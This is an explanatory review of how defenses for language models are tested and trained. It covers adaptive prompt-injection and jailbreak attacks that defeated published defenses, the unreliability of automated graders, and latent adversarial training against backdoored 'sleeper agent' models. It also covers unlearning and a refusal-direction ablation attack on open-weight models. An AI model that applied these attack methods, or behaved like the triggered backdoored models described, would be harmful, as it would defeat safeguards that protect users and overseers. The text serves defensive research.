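CHASE was tested against five attack methods that were new to the defended model, but nobody had designed them to beat CHASE. An adaptive attacker studies the defense, looks for its weaknesses and tries again after each failure. A test that replays a fixed list of known attacks leaves this out. Such a test also gets easier to pass over time, because developers can train on the listed attacks or adjust a defense until those attacks stop working.

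*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defenses with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Extra attempts can account for much of a difference like this. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), letting the attacker try again raised the success rate by 8 to 40 percentage points across four defenses and two models. On one of the models, most of the increase remained when the attacker couldn't see the responses.

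### Twelve defenses that had looked strong

In the best-known test of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

All of the attacks followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them against the defended system, and uses the most promising ones to propose more. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with gradients, with reinforcement learning, with a language model that rewrote earlier candidates, and with more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work and kept the defense's own benchmark where they could, so the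 rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

Three of the 12 defenses relied on training with attack data:

- Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, failed against 100% of the attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.
- MetaSecAlign, which protects agents from prompt injection, had reported a 2% attack success rate on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks. The adaptive search reached 96%.
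- StruQ trains a model to keep a user's instructions separate from the data it reads. The attack succeeded in every case tried.

According to Nasr and colleagues, training a language model on a fixed set of attacks repeats a mistake from early work on images. They write that only searching for new attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack the search covers.

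Their evidence for that comparison comes from image classifiers, since they did not train a language model in both ways. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a self-play experiment, in which a continually updated attacker produced a safer model than a fixed set of attacks did. But searching for attacks during training does not guarantee a successful defense. Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defenses, used a detector trained on a min-max objective, and Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

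### What a sound test needs

These results suggest six requirements:

1. The attacker knows how the defense works.
2. The report states how many attempts the attacker had, and with what access and computing power.
3. The attacker uses several search methods.
4. Skilled people also attack the system.
5. People check the grader that decides which attacks succeeded.
6. The test counts harmless requests that the system refuses or interrupts.

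Information about the defense clearly helped the attack against MELON, which looks for injected instructions by running the model twice and comparing its actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full information.

The number of attempts can matter even more. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's instructions and let an automated attacker send ten prompts per round and learn from the replies. They compared nine configurations, including one with no defense, which broke immediately. After 25 rounds, none of the others had leaked nearly everything. In longer runs, five defenses that relied on the model's own judgment did, between rounds 39 and 277. Their leak scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped within a single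 round, so a short test would have given little warning.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense relying on the model eventually broke, but their figures include an exception. When they combined all the defenses except a filter on the model's output, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, and the worst leak scored too low to have included a secret.

The output filter did best, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. It is ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the model's instructions, so an attacker can't change what it blocks by rewording a prompt. However, the scoring program also looked for matching text, so both could have missed a leak in another form. None of the nine configurations used adversarial training. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose tools the paper recommends, so an independent replication would be useful.

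Adaptive attacks do not always succeed more often than fixed ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defense that operates outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. But the adaptive result comes from a single handwritten attack, and a broader search may find a stronger one.

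The case for including human testers has changed since 2025. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. In 2026, OpenAI ran its attacker GPT-Red on a copy of another prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while people found one in 13%. People may still find attacks that an automated search misses, but a system that withstands human testers could fail against a stronger automated attacker.

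### Checking the grader

In some tests of agents, a program can check the log for the forbidden action. Jailbreak tests require judging whether an answer is harmful, and researchers usually use another language model for this.

A published attack success rate counts the responses that a grader flags as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people checked 6,642 responses flagged by one automated grader and rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. Four other graders, tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, were right only slightly more than half the time on average. They would probably do better on a full set of responses, since the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognize.

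False alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and a test counts the attack as successful if any response is flagged. If the errors are independent, 300 harmless responses have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of producing at least one false success. Best-of-N, which may try thousands of variations on one request, looked like the strongest attack in one of the paper's comparisons but was the weakest after correction for false alarms.

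Researchers can correct the reported success rate by multiplying it by the share of responses flagged as harmful that people confirm. If the reported rate is 80% and people confirm 30% of a random sample of flagged responses, the corrected rate is 24%. This doesn't account for harmful answers that the grader missed, so people should also check some unflagged responses. Using several graders doesn't replace these human checks, because graders have sometimes agreed almost unanimously and been wrong.

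An attack that uses the grader's score to improve itself may also learn to fool the grader. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker raise its score without revealing anything about the defense, so they checked their attacks by hand.

Even a simple grading rule can make models appear to differ when they don't. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first used a rule that looked for standard refusal phrases, which gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model grading the same responses gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which accounted for at least 49 of the 102 successes it counted against Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had not yet validated either grader against human labels, so the second pair of figures may also be wrong.

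### Narrower goals

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that researchers make these problems worse by combining too many questions in one score. Some benchmarks, for example, count the reproduction of copyrighted text as a security failure. A model never trained to avoid this will score worse, even if attacks hardly change its behavior.

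Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing each kind of harm separately, using models that other researchers can also examine, and publishing results on shared leaderboards. Image research had these advantages. It also had a simple check on the attack, since an attacker who may replace the whole picture should always succeed. They note that this check does not work for language models, because even attacks with no limit on the text can fail without a lot of manual work. A failed attack may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poor.

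Each result from a narrow test covers less. A model that resists requests for malicious code may still give dangerous medical advice. Schwinn and colleagues accept this limitation and present narrow tests as a complement to broader assessments. Developers deciding whether to release a chatbot would still need broader assessments, in which people look for failures that no benchmark defines.

### The cost in false alarms

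A system can pass an attack test by blocking too much, as CHASE's refusals of harmless requests showed. Detectors that monitor web agents have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built deceptive web pages and refined them against each defense for up to ten rounds. The refined pages succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both when agents saw only screenshots and when they also received a list of the page's elements.

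That average is a poor measure of the effect of adapting, because most of the defenses had barely reduced the success of the original pages. The effect was clearest for a detector called SnapGuard. On the second kind of agent, the original pages had a 15.9% success rate against it, and the refined pages had an 80.6% success rate.

The researchers then retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The table compares it with the original detector.

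| | Screenshot agents, original | Screenshot agents, retrained | Agents with page elements, original | Agents with page elements, retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks that succeeded | 91.5% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless versions of the pages flagged | 1.1% | 38.9% | 1.1% | 76.7% |

In practice, the retrained detector would interrupt many legitimate tasks, so it is not the perfect defense it would appear to be from the first row alone. The success rates for the original detector also come from the unrefined pages, so the 0% does not show how well the retrained detector would do if the attacker adapted again.

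### What Google and OpenAI report

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that training Gemini against prompt injection had significantly lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks, but said that no model is completely immune. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, that adversarial training helped but was not enough on its own.

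*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a newer report from the company, has more detailed figures. It reports that attacks from a public human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers wanted to know whether this meant prompt injection was solved.

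The researchers created 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes that exact action with almost exactly the right details, so the test doesn't need a language model as a grader. The attacker is a group of 16 agents that share notes and have 20 attempts each, or 320 in total. The researchers switched off the defenses that normally surround Gemini, so the results measure the models alone. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

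| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

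Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the weaker model, so a test with that attacker alone would have suggested that it was secure. It resisted a copy of itself in only 66 of the 100 scenarios. With so few scenarios, the sampling error on that figure is about nine percentage points either way. The newer Gemini models differ from the older ones in many ways, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

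When the attacker could use what it had learned in earlier scenarios, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon fell from 34% to 5%. A stated attack budget should therefore include what the attacker learned beforehand. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for the attacker to separate a model's ability to resist manipulation from its ability to refuse harmful actions. A model that takes a harmless unrelated action might still refuse a harmful one, so their figures do not estimate how often a real attack would cause damage.

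OpenAI trained its browser agent against an automated attacker. In later work on GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. On OpenAI's hardest test of such attacks, the model made one-sixth as many mistakes as the best production model from four months earlier. It responded correctly more than 97% of the time on several tests of injections hidden in web pages and developer tools.

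OpenAI measured the 0.05% in settings not used for training, but with the same attacker that supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks. The figure is therefore good evidence that the training worked in new settings, but weaker evidence about other attackers. One class of attacks discovered by an early version of GPT-Red had success rates above 95% against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that these attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be much higher than the overall average. OpenAI also says normal capabilities were unaffected, but it did not include a refusal rate in the announcement.

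The Google and OpenAI figures can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's is the share of individual attempts that succeed, while Google's is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker with 320 attempts would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an adaptive attacker learns from failures and some scenarios are easier than others. But the calculation shows how a very low success rate per attempt can become a substantial risk over many attempts.

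### The value of making attacks harder

Developers can reply that a defense may be worth using even if it can be broken. Google DeepMind says its goal is to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". Nasr and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. They acknowledge that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, but they would not call a defense secure if someone could break it with a day's use of ordinary computing equipment.

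Suppose each attempt costs an attacker five cents. At a success rate of 10%, the attacker needs ten attempts on average and spends 50 cents. At 0.05%, the attacker needs 2,000 attempts on average and spends $100, which isn't worth it to steal $20 from one person.

Making attacks harder to find protects less if the same attack works on many targets, because the attacker has to search only once. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took pages that had succeeded against one agent and tried them unchanged on two others. The pages worked between 84% and 95% of the time on average. This defense therefore works best when attackers have to redesign the attack for each target, and when the developer can detect and block a successful attack before others reuse it.

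The acceptable attack success rate also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. An agent that occasionally adds an unwanted calendar entry does little harm, and halving the success rate roughly halves that harm. An agent that can empty a bank account needs limits on its permissions, however well it does in tests. Kurakin and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on model training alone, and Google lists adversarial training as one part of a layered defense for Gemini.

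## Training a model under disturbances of its internal activations

Searching for prompts that make a language model fail is slow because an attacker can only swap one word for another. In LAT, the adversary instead changes the model's activations. These are continuous, so a gradient search can adjust them directly, as PGD adjusts pixels, without finding words that would have the same effect.

To set this up, a developer divides the model at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns an input into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. Casper and colleagues write the objective as

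$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The only difference from perturbation training is that δ is added after f instead of before it. One round goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of inputs through the model up to the chosen layer.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use PGD to find the change to the activations, within the limit ε, that does the most damage to the output.
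3. Apply that change, calculate the loss on the desired output, and take a gradient step on the weights.
4. Train on ordinary examples without any disturbance, so that the model stays useful.

The disturbances exist only during training. Afterwards the model runs normally, at no extra cost.

### Targeted and untargeted adversaries

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted adversary, which tries to make the desired output less likely and does not care what replaces it. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted one, which pushes the model toward a particular bad output. Their training data pair each harmful request x with a harmless completion c, usually a refusal, and a harmful completion r. The adversary minimizes

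$$-\log P\big(r\mid f(x)+\delta\big)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

and the model then minimizes the same expression with c and r exchanged.

The two adversaries can choose very different disturbances. Suppose one disturbance gives a refusal a probability of 0.10, a harmful answer 0.05 and nonsense 0.85. Another gives a refusal 0.30, a harmful answer 0.65 and nonsense 0.05. The untargeted adversary chooses the first because the loss on the refusal is higher, at 2.30 compared with 1.20. The targeted adversary chooses the second because its own loss is lower, at 0.79 compared with 3.10. Only the second disturbance trains the model to resist a harmful answer.

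Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted training on Llama-3-8B. Untargeted training did less harm to general performance and protected about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. However, a targeted adversary needs examples of the failure to aim at, and Casper and colleagues had wanted a method that works without them.

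### Choosing the layers, the limit and the ordinary data

Developers have no theory for choosing which layer to disturb. Casper and colleagues tried several and settled on an early one in language models, such as layer 4 of 32. In their image classifier, they chose the activations after all the convolutional blocks. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from disturbing four layers spaced evenly through the network than from disturbing a single layer.

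The limit on the disturbance is even harder to choose. People can judge a change of 8/255 to a pixel by looking at the image, but they have no similar way to judge a Euclidean distance of 6 between two lists of several thousand activations. Some activations also vary far more than others, so the same change can be trivial for one and extreme for another. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling the activations to correct for this and found no clear difference in the results. They also clipped the disturbed activations to the range seen in the undisturbed batch, to keep the adversary out of irrelevant regions of activation space. They still found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than adversarial training on inputs.

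Sheshadri and colleagues took their ordinary data from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and used it in two ways. They trained Llama-2 to reproduce the answers in the collection. For Llama-3, they instead penalized any difference between its predictions and those of the original model, measured by KL divergence. The second approach generally worked better. They suggest that it avoids teaching a capable model to imitate answers worse than its own.

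### Disturbing the embeddings

A developer can also disturb the word embeddings that enter the network's first layer. Casper and colleagues regard embeddings as the model's first internal state and use embedding-space training as their baseline for text. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, report that searching for attacks in this space is orders of magnitude more efficient than searching for adversarial text. Their algorithm, continuous adversarial training (CAT), combines a loss on disturbed harmful requests with a loss on ordinary data. A variant called CAPO omits the ordinary data. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained in these ways can also resist attacks made of real text.

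The adversary in this method adds a vector of limited length to each token's embedding and searches for the combination of vectors that makes a harmful answer most likely. The model then learns to make a refusal more likely relative to that answer. Most of the disturbed embeddings don't correspond to real text, so *MixAT* (2025) also trains on some attacks made of real tokens. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), adding these attacks improves performance and takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO.

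### What the adversary can and cannot reach

Casper and colleagues describe attacks on activations as a relaxation of attacks on inputs, since the adversary has an easier problem when it doesn't have to find an input. How much this helps depends on which activations fall within the limit.

Suppose the input is a single number x and the chosen layer has two activations, x and x². Real inputs can then produce only activations of the form (x, x²). A training input of 0.2, for example, produces (0.2, 0.04). Suppose the adversary can move these activations to any point within a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

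The ball contains (0.2, 0.5), which is 0.46 from the center. No input produces that point, because the square of 0.2 is 0.04. A failure there can never occur in use, but training still penalizes it. The input x = 1 produces (1, 1), which is about 1.25 from the center and therefore outside the ball, so a model could behave perfectly throughout the ball and still fail on that input. Success inside the ball is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success on every input.

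The ball includes the activations of every input between about −0.29 and 0.59, so a proof that the model behaves well throughout the ball would cover all of those inputs. For a language model, nobody knows which prompts have activations within the limit, and a gradient search cannot guarantee that the model behaves well at points it has not checked. A disturbed list of activations also may not correspond to any situation, whereas the pseudo-inputs in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* do describe one.

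Only tests on real inputs can show whether latent adversarial training (LAT) works, because a low loss under disturbance is not its aim. Casper and colleagues write that the threat they consider is "*not* an attacker that has access to the latent space", meaning the model's internal activations.

### Casper and colleagues' tests

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in a model and then trained it further on clean data. They compared further training on adversarial inputs, on adversarial activations, and on activations disturbed at random by the same amount. For each kind of training, they tried several limits on the size of the disturbance and saved the model at several points. They then measured the area under the curve formed by the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness.

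The gains were largest for images. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet and tested it with 18 of the 20 attacks in a published collection, leaving out FGSM and PGD because they resemble the training attack. LAT produced all the best trade-offs and improved the area for held-out attacks by 68% more than input training did. The figure was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a patch pasted onto the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a feature that occurs naturally in some photographs.

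These percentages compare improvements in an area, so they do not mean that accuracy rose by 68 points. LAT also had one more setting to tune, the layer to disturb, which Casper and colleagues chose for good ordinary and robust performance. Still, random disturbances of the same size did worse, which suggests that the adversarial search helped.

The text classification experiment used Redwood's injury data and disturbed layer 3 of 24. LAT did slightly better than embedding-space training, by 1.1% on attacks written by people and 1.0% on backdoors. It did best where ordinary performance and robustness were evenly balanced, but embedding-space or random disturbances gave some of the other best trade-offs. The test was fair to both adversarial methods because neither used human-written attacks in training.

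The results for text generation were mixed. In experiments on two datasets, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on equal amounts of desirable and undesirable text, planted eight backdoors, and then tried to remove the undesirable behavior by training on desirable text alone. On the first dataset, LAT was better than embedding-space training at making the model forget undesirable text. On the second, the methods were hard to tell apart because the desirable and undesirable texts were so similar. At removing the backdoors, LAT did better on the second dataset and worse on the first, although the backdoors were the same.

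Some training runs strengthened a backdoor, even though the training data did not include its trigger. This happened with random, embedding-space and latent disturbances, at certain disturbance limits and stopping points. Casper and colleagues point to earlier work on sleeper agents, in which adversarial training also strengthened a backdoor. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether this is happening, so more training does not necessarily make a model safer.

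### Jailbreaks and the comparison with R2D2

Unlike Casper and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreaks, using six attacks. AutoPrompt, like GCG, uses gradients to choose words that raise the chance of a harmful answer, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column is for a model trained with refusals, embedding-space disturbances and latent disturbances together.

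| Test | Before training | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent disturbances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct requests, success rate | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
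| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The combination protected the model better than refusal training did against every attack that still worked, but it lowered the score on the knowledge test by about 2.5 points. The Llama-3 experiment did not include a model trained with only refusals and embedding disturbances, so it does not show how much disturbing the deeper layers helped.

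The absolute success rates depend on the grader. With a different one, PAIR's rate against the original model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases, most of the successes recorded even by their main grader may have been false alarms. The ranking of the methods was similar under both graders.

The Llama-2 experiments also compared LAT with R2D2, which trains a model to refuse requests that carry adversarial suffixes made with GCG. R2D2 needed about 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as plain refusal training, while refusal training combined with LAT needed nine times as many. The combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used about 1/36 of the GPU time. Embedding-space training without LAT also needed nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, so the saving comes from searching continuous numbers instead of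 text. A developer can get this saving without disturbing activations in the deeper layers.

### Backdoors and the sleeper-agent claim

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried to remove backdoors from five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a keyword appeared. They assumed the developer does not know the keyword and has only a rough idea of the behavior. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two responses. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones.

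DPO alone helped little, and in one case it strengthened the backdoor. Adding LAT made a large difference. In one model, the average score with the keyword present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and +2.7 after DPO with LAT. Scores without the keyword were almost the same for the two methods. The weakest result came from a model whose score with the keyword rose from −4.6 to only about zero, while its score without the keyword was 3.9, so the keyword may have kept some of its effect.

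The paper suggests that LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". The term "Sleeper Agent" comes from a 2024 study of models that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test those models. The five models they tested had keywords as triggers, fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a hidden behavior of a known kind. The adversary had examples of harmful text to aim for, although these did not come from the backdoored models. If a model had a hidden behavior that nobody had thought of, a targeted adversary would have no examples to use. The experiments are good evidence that LAT can remove some backdoors without the trigger, but they do not support the broader claim.

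### Making a model forget

The same method can help with unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. The adversary disturbs the activations to bring the unwanted knowledge back, and the model learns not to produce it. Sheshadri and colleagues first applied this to the Harry Potter books. When they gave the model a summary of the books as a hint, its familiarity score was 0.116 after the baseline method and 0.039 with LAT, compared with 0.575 for the original model.

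They also tested knowledge of potentially dangerous biology with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The original model scored 62.5%. Training it to do badly on biology documents lowered its score to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it further, to 26.9%.

Much of the knowledge was easy to restore. The researchers trained the model up to 20 times on two examples from the unwanted material. The score rose to 63.0% after unlearning without LAT and to 55.4% after unlearning with it. Averaged over biology and computer security and over two unlearning methods, this retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the unlearning had not used LAT, and 59.9% when it had. Two examples could hardly have restored so much knowledge if it had really gone. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the parts of a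 network that cause harmful behavior.

### Tests by people and by a competitor

None of the six attacks that Sheshadri and colleagues measured involved a conversation with a person. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), expert red teamers attacked four defenses by chatting with the models over several turns, and they succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks did. The researchers released the 537 successful conversations. The red teamers also recovered biosecurity knowledge from a model that had gone through RMU, one of the three unlearning methods that Sheshadri and colleagues had combined with LAT. Low success rates under automated attacks are therefore weak evidence that a LAT model would resist a persistent human attacker.

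Researchers at Apple and ETH Zurich reported a comparison more favorable to LAT. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) proposed a defense that adjusts selected features while the model is running, and tested it against several others, including LAT, on four models. On three, LAT reached a higher level of safety than their own method could. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but LAT reduced the model's usefulness more. LAT had about twice as much training data, and its strength is fixed once training ends, whereas their method can be made stronger or weaker. The result on the first three models is more convincing because the researchers had no obvious reason to favor LAT.

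### How LAT changes the way a model refuses

An open-weight model faces attackers who can change its activations, even though LAT does not aim to stop them. One known attack exploits the fact that a model's tendency to refuse lies largely along a single direction in its activations. The attacker averages the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1. The attack then removes that direction, r, from every activation vector x:

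$$x' = x-(r\cdot x)\,r$$

For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (5, 0), then r·x is 3 and x′ is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions. They had expected the disturbances to spread it over more, which would have made this attack harder. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-chat with embedding disturbances and another with disturbances at layer 4 (LAT), and measured how the activations for harmful requests differed from those for harmless ones. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences in the LAT model, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding-space training.

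After each model's own refusal direction was removed, the embedding-trained model refused 38.1% of harmful requests, the original model 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%. The LAT model was clearly weaker than the embedding-trained model, but its margin of error overlaps with the original model's, so it is not clear that LAT made the model weaker than the original. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective against all three models. The study covers one small model and one kind of attack, but it gives developers of open-weight models reason not to assume that LAT protects against someone who edits the activations.

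### A theory of continuous training

Why should practice with impossible embeddings help against real prompts? Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result for a much simpler system. Their model is a linear version of a transformer. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a linear relationship and one unsolved question. During training, an adversary disturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. During testing, an attacker changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. Fu and Wang show that the error under attack is at most of the order

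$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+\text{a constant}$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε in training lowers the first term, so disturbing the embeddings does limit the damage from attacks on the input.

In the simplest case, each input is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, the embedding leaves it unchanged, and the prompt contains many examples. The trained model then outputs the correct prediction multiplied by about 1/(1 + ε²), which is half the correct answer at ε = 1 and a tenth at ε = 3. The effect of the attacker's changes shrinks by the same factor. The model becomes robust by responding less to everything in its prompt, including the examples it needs, and the constant in the bound accounts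 for the resulting error.

The theorem does not apply directly to real language models, because they are not linear and their attackers choose from a list of tokens. But Fu and Wang's experiments show a similar loss of usefulness. The table compares ordinary CAT with their improved version, which also pushes the singular values of the embedding matrix closer together. The win rate is how often a grader preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

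| Model | GCG success: before, CAT, improved | Win rate: before, CAT, improved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6%, 12.6%, 16.4% | 76.9%, 36.7%, 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6%, 7.4%, 7.6% | 91.0%, 15.8%, 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2%, 3.4%, 2.4% | 86.0%, 45.7%, 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2%, 20.6%, 16.8% | 91.1%, 77.1%, 74.1% |

CAT made Mistral much harder to attack, but Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. The improved version recovered part of the drop on two models and made it worse on Llama-3.1. Its benefit may not come from the singular values, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in the improved version and 0.5 in ordinary CAT, and the lower weight alone could preserve usefulness. When they varied the weight of the new term between 0.2 and 1.0, the results showed almost no pattern.

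### Training on 66 personality statements

LAT can reduce jailbreaks even when the training data contain no harmful requests. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models on 66 short statements from a public collection of personality-test items. In the main version, each statement describes an undesirable trait, such as "I insult people", and the correct response is to disagree. The adversary disturbs the embeddings and four layers to make the model agree, and the model learns to disagree anyway. Training takes minutes on one GPU.

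On Qwen3-8B, this brought the success rate of direct harmful requests and five jailbreak methods close to zero, with little change in general ability. Targeted LAT, trained on 4,947 harmful requests and stopped when it began to damage the model, did no better. On Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT was slightly ahead on some attacks. Two of the attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, optimized their prompts against the trained model, but nobody designed an attack specifically around the personality training.

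Why the method works is less clear. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on reversed answers, which taught them to agree with bad traits, and on traits unrelated to safety, such as an interest in art. Both versions also eventually made harmful requests fail, but only after severe damage to general ability. Some of the fall in attack success may therefore come from the disturbances, whatever the statements are about. The choice of statements did affect how much ability the model kept. At a 5% success rate for direct requests, the main version scored at least 19% higher on a short knowledge test than any alternative.

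*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, had weaker results. It used both good and bad traits. On Llama-2, the balanced version reduced GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%, and TAP's from 21% to 20%. On Llama-3, GCG's rate fell from 27% to zero. A developer can't assume that 66 statements will be enough for a different model, and neither study included a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

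### Disturbances that produce different failures

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticized targeted LAT for covering too few kinds of failure. The adversary usually aims for one fixed harmful answer, so the model trains repeatedly against simple compliance. Real jailbreaks also lead models to answer in character, in computer code or in another language.

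Their adversary learns a set of directions without aiming for a target answer. It adds them one at a time to the activations in an early layer and records the average shift that each causes in a deeper layer. It then maximizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. This norm is larger when the shifts are large and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The model learns to refuse harmful requests whichever of the directions is added.

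The table shows how harmful the models' answers were under five of the seven attacks tested, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B: before, targeted, target-free | Llama-3-8B: before, targeted, target-free |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCG | 49.9, 6.9, 1.3 | 29.8, 4.5, 2.2 |
| TAP | 34.3, 17.7, 11.6 | 21.2, 7.8, 6.3 |
| Few-shot examples | 18.3, 5.8, 1.7 | 12.2, 6.8, 7.5 |
| Other languages | 15.8, 6.4, 3.7 | 10.0, 4.2, 3.5 |
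| Requests disguised as code | 23.3, 19.9, 6.3 | 22.3, 19.2, 8.3 |

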